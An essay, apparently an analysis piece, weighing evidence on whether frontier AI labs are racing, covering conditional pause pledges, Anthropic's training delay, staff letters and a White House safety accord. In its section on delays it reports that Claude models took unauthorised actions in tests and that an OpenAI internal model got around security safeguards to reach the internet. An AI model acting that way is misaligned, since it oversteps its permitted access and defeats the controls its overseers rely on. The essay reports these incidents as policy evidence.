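An innocent reason for such a clause is that a lab prevents little harm by refusing to give instructions for a dangerous weapon if a rival's model already gives them to anyone. But the clause also protects OpenAI from losing business to a less careful competitor, and outsiders can't tell from the text alone which reason matters more. The public announcement would at least let them see when OpenAI uses the clause and check whether the rival's model was as dangerous as OpenAI said.

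Anthropic went further and in 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development. Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. In the new policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

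Kaplan's explanation closely matches the definition of a race, because Anthropic gave up a form of caution it had valued and named its rivals as the reason. But Semafor reports that Anthropic also wanted more flexible responses than the old policy's single trigger allowed, and a company may blame its competitors for a change it wanted anyway. If Anthropic restored the pledge once its rivals had made the same one, that would show that competition had been the real obstacle.

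A conditional promise can also be an offer to cooperate. In June 2026, Anthropic published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, that called for major labs to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says the company would pause only if its competitors verifiably did the same. That position is sensible for a lab in a stag hunt, but a lab that never expects its rivals to agree could take it without expecting to pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares days before the report came out.

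OpenAI's Charter includes a commitment against racing. If a project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project", as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI can still decide that no rival is close enough or careful enough, so its continued competition with Anthropic and Google doesn't clearly break the promise. It would break the promise if it admitted that a rival met the conditions and kept competing anyway.

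### Models kept inside the lab

A lab in ordinary competition has good reason to sell a new model quickly if rivals will soon match it, but a lab racing to automate research may gain more by keeping the model for its own researchers. A delayed release may therefore be a sign of a race, though labs also delay for other reasons. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. This was long before AI could do much AI research, and OpenAI spent part of the delay on safety work.

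OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models to selected partners first and have slowed other releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This limits misuse and costs the labs some revenue, but it slows a lab's research only if the lab also withholds the model from its own researchers. Outsiders therefore need to know when internal use begins as well as when the model is released.

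Secrecy about methods is harder to interpret. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment may help protect its lead, but most companies guard trade secrets whether or not they are racing. It would be more worrying if a lab hid safety findings that would help its rivals avoid accidents, because ordinary commercial interests give it less reason to hide those.

### The labs ask for a slower pace

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lab employees asked the US government in July 2026 to help build tools to slow AI development. It first had 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a later copy lists 1,386. The statement describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to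 stop unilaterally".

The letter is close to direct testimony, from people who can see the labs' plans, that the labs are racing. But the signatories chose to sign, so they may be more worried than their colleagues, and signing did not slow their employers down. They also asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's response that the world may need to pace AI development "at some point in the future".

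The first actual delays followed accidents. After Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests, Anthropic paused some training, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. These delays are weak evidence about whether the companies are racing, because a factory also stops its production line after an accident, whatever its competitors do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the delays were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

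Later in September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every lab would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn a lot about what goes wrong by studying current models.

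*'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposal within a day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to labs trying to outdo each other, so it has more to lose from a slowdown than they do.

Competition law is part of the reason the many leaders who want a slower pace don't just agree on one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* lists a joint pause as one form of safety cooperation, and it lists restrictions on output among the antitrust concerns that such cooperation raises. Amodei likewise says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The lack of a joint slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of racing than it would be if labs were free to make such agreements.

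### What Anthropic's delay costs

On November 30, Amodei announced the first delay that was not a response to an accident. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving future models' capabilities.

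*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. By contrast, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), who gives the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low.

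The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start training in January with better methods than it had in November. Its next model may come out six weeks late but be better than it would have been on time, so capability would fall only a little behind schedule.

If Lifland is right, Anthropic has given up very little speed, so the delay is weak evidence against racing. If Amodei is right, Anthropic has given up much of its lead with no guarantee that its rivals will follow, which a company in a prisoner's dilemma would not do. Investors don't seem to have expected much damage, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh. If investors had thought the company was losing a winner-take-all race, the shares should have fallen, though investors may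 have cared more about lower legal and political risks.

The delay may also have been smaller than it seems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Outside evaluators could settle the question by comparing the new schedule with the company's internal plans from before the decision.

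Anthropic's conduct is easier to interpret when its promises are set beside their cost:

| Step | Condition | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start the next pretraining run six weeks late | None | 2 to 3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model for capability research | None, but an experiment | About 2 weeks |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before doing so | A law that covers every frontier lab | About 2 months |
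| Pause frontier development | Rivals verifiably pause too | As long as the pause lasts |

The first estimate is for dangerous capabilities in general. The next two are Lifland's estimates of how long the waiting periods would delay the full automation of AI research if labs kept to them throughout. For AI that can do nearly all office work, the delays would be about four weeks and three and a half to five months, respectively.

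Anthropic acts alone when a step would delay it by days or weeks, but asks for a law or matching action from rivals when the delay would be months. In ordinary competition, a lab that thought a 60-day wait was worthwhile could adopt it alone, because a two-month delay would do it only limited harm. The pattern therefore fits a race better than ordinary competition, although Anthropic may also believe that a long wait would achieve little while its rivals carried on.

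Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that nobody can control, the waits would total 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei responds to this kind of demand in the November essay. He argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

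Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a "Race to the Top" on safety, and that this pushes other labs to race on both superintelligence and safety. If so, Anthropic's good intentions make it go faster, a tension Amodei partly concedes.

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but is wary of his incentives. He observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company. Altman said in September that OpenAI would put off its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". By Karpf's standard, that would be a stronger sign of concern, but OpenAI gave up less than it might have because it could still raise billions privately.

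Karpf's objection to the evaluators matters more for reading the signs. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires banks to admit them and fines back them up. He argues that evaluators invited by a lab will either earn lab salaries and depend on the lab, or earn far less and soon apply for jobs there. Evaluators are best placed to find out whether a lab cut its tests when a rival was about to release a model, so if they lack independence, some of the most useful signs become unreliable.

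### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A lab should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

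The White House AI safety accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, while Amodei called it only "a start". Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of its recommendations.

Labs would probably have signed it whether or not they were racing, because it lets each of them go as fast as it likes. For the same reason, Gan predicts that it won't slow them down. It could still produce better evidence later. An outside auditor could record how long each lab tests its models and why it shortens a test, and labs could learn at regular meetings whether their rivals really want a slower pace. Neither would help much if the auditors' findings stayed secret.

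### What rivals do next

How OpenAI and Google respond to Anthropic's delay should offer some evidence of why the labs have been rushing. Lotz reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay on the same day calling for shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, but publishing it did not require OpenAI to slow down. If OpenAI and Google also postpone training or adopt a waiting period of their own, their earlier haste probably came from fear of one another. If they bring training forward to take advantage of the delay, the labs are more likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma.

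They may also do neither, because their schedules depend on when new data centres open, or because they agree with Lifland that the delay hardly matters. Six weeks is little time to change plans for a model that takes months to train. A longer delay, announced in advance and confirmed by outside evaluators, would be a much better test.
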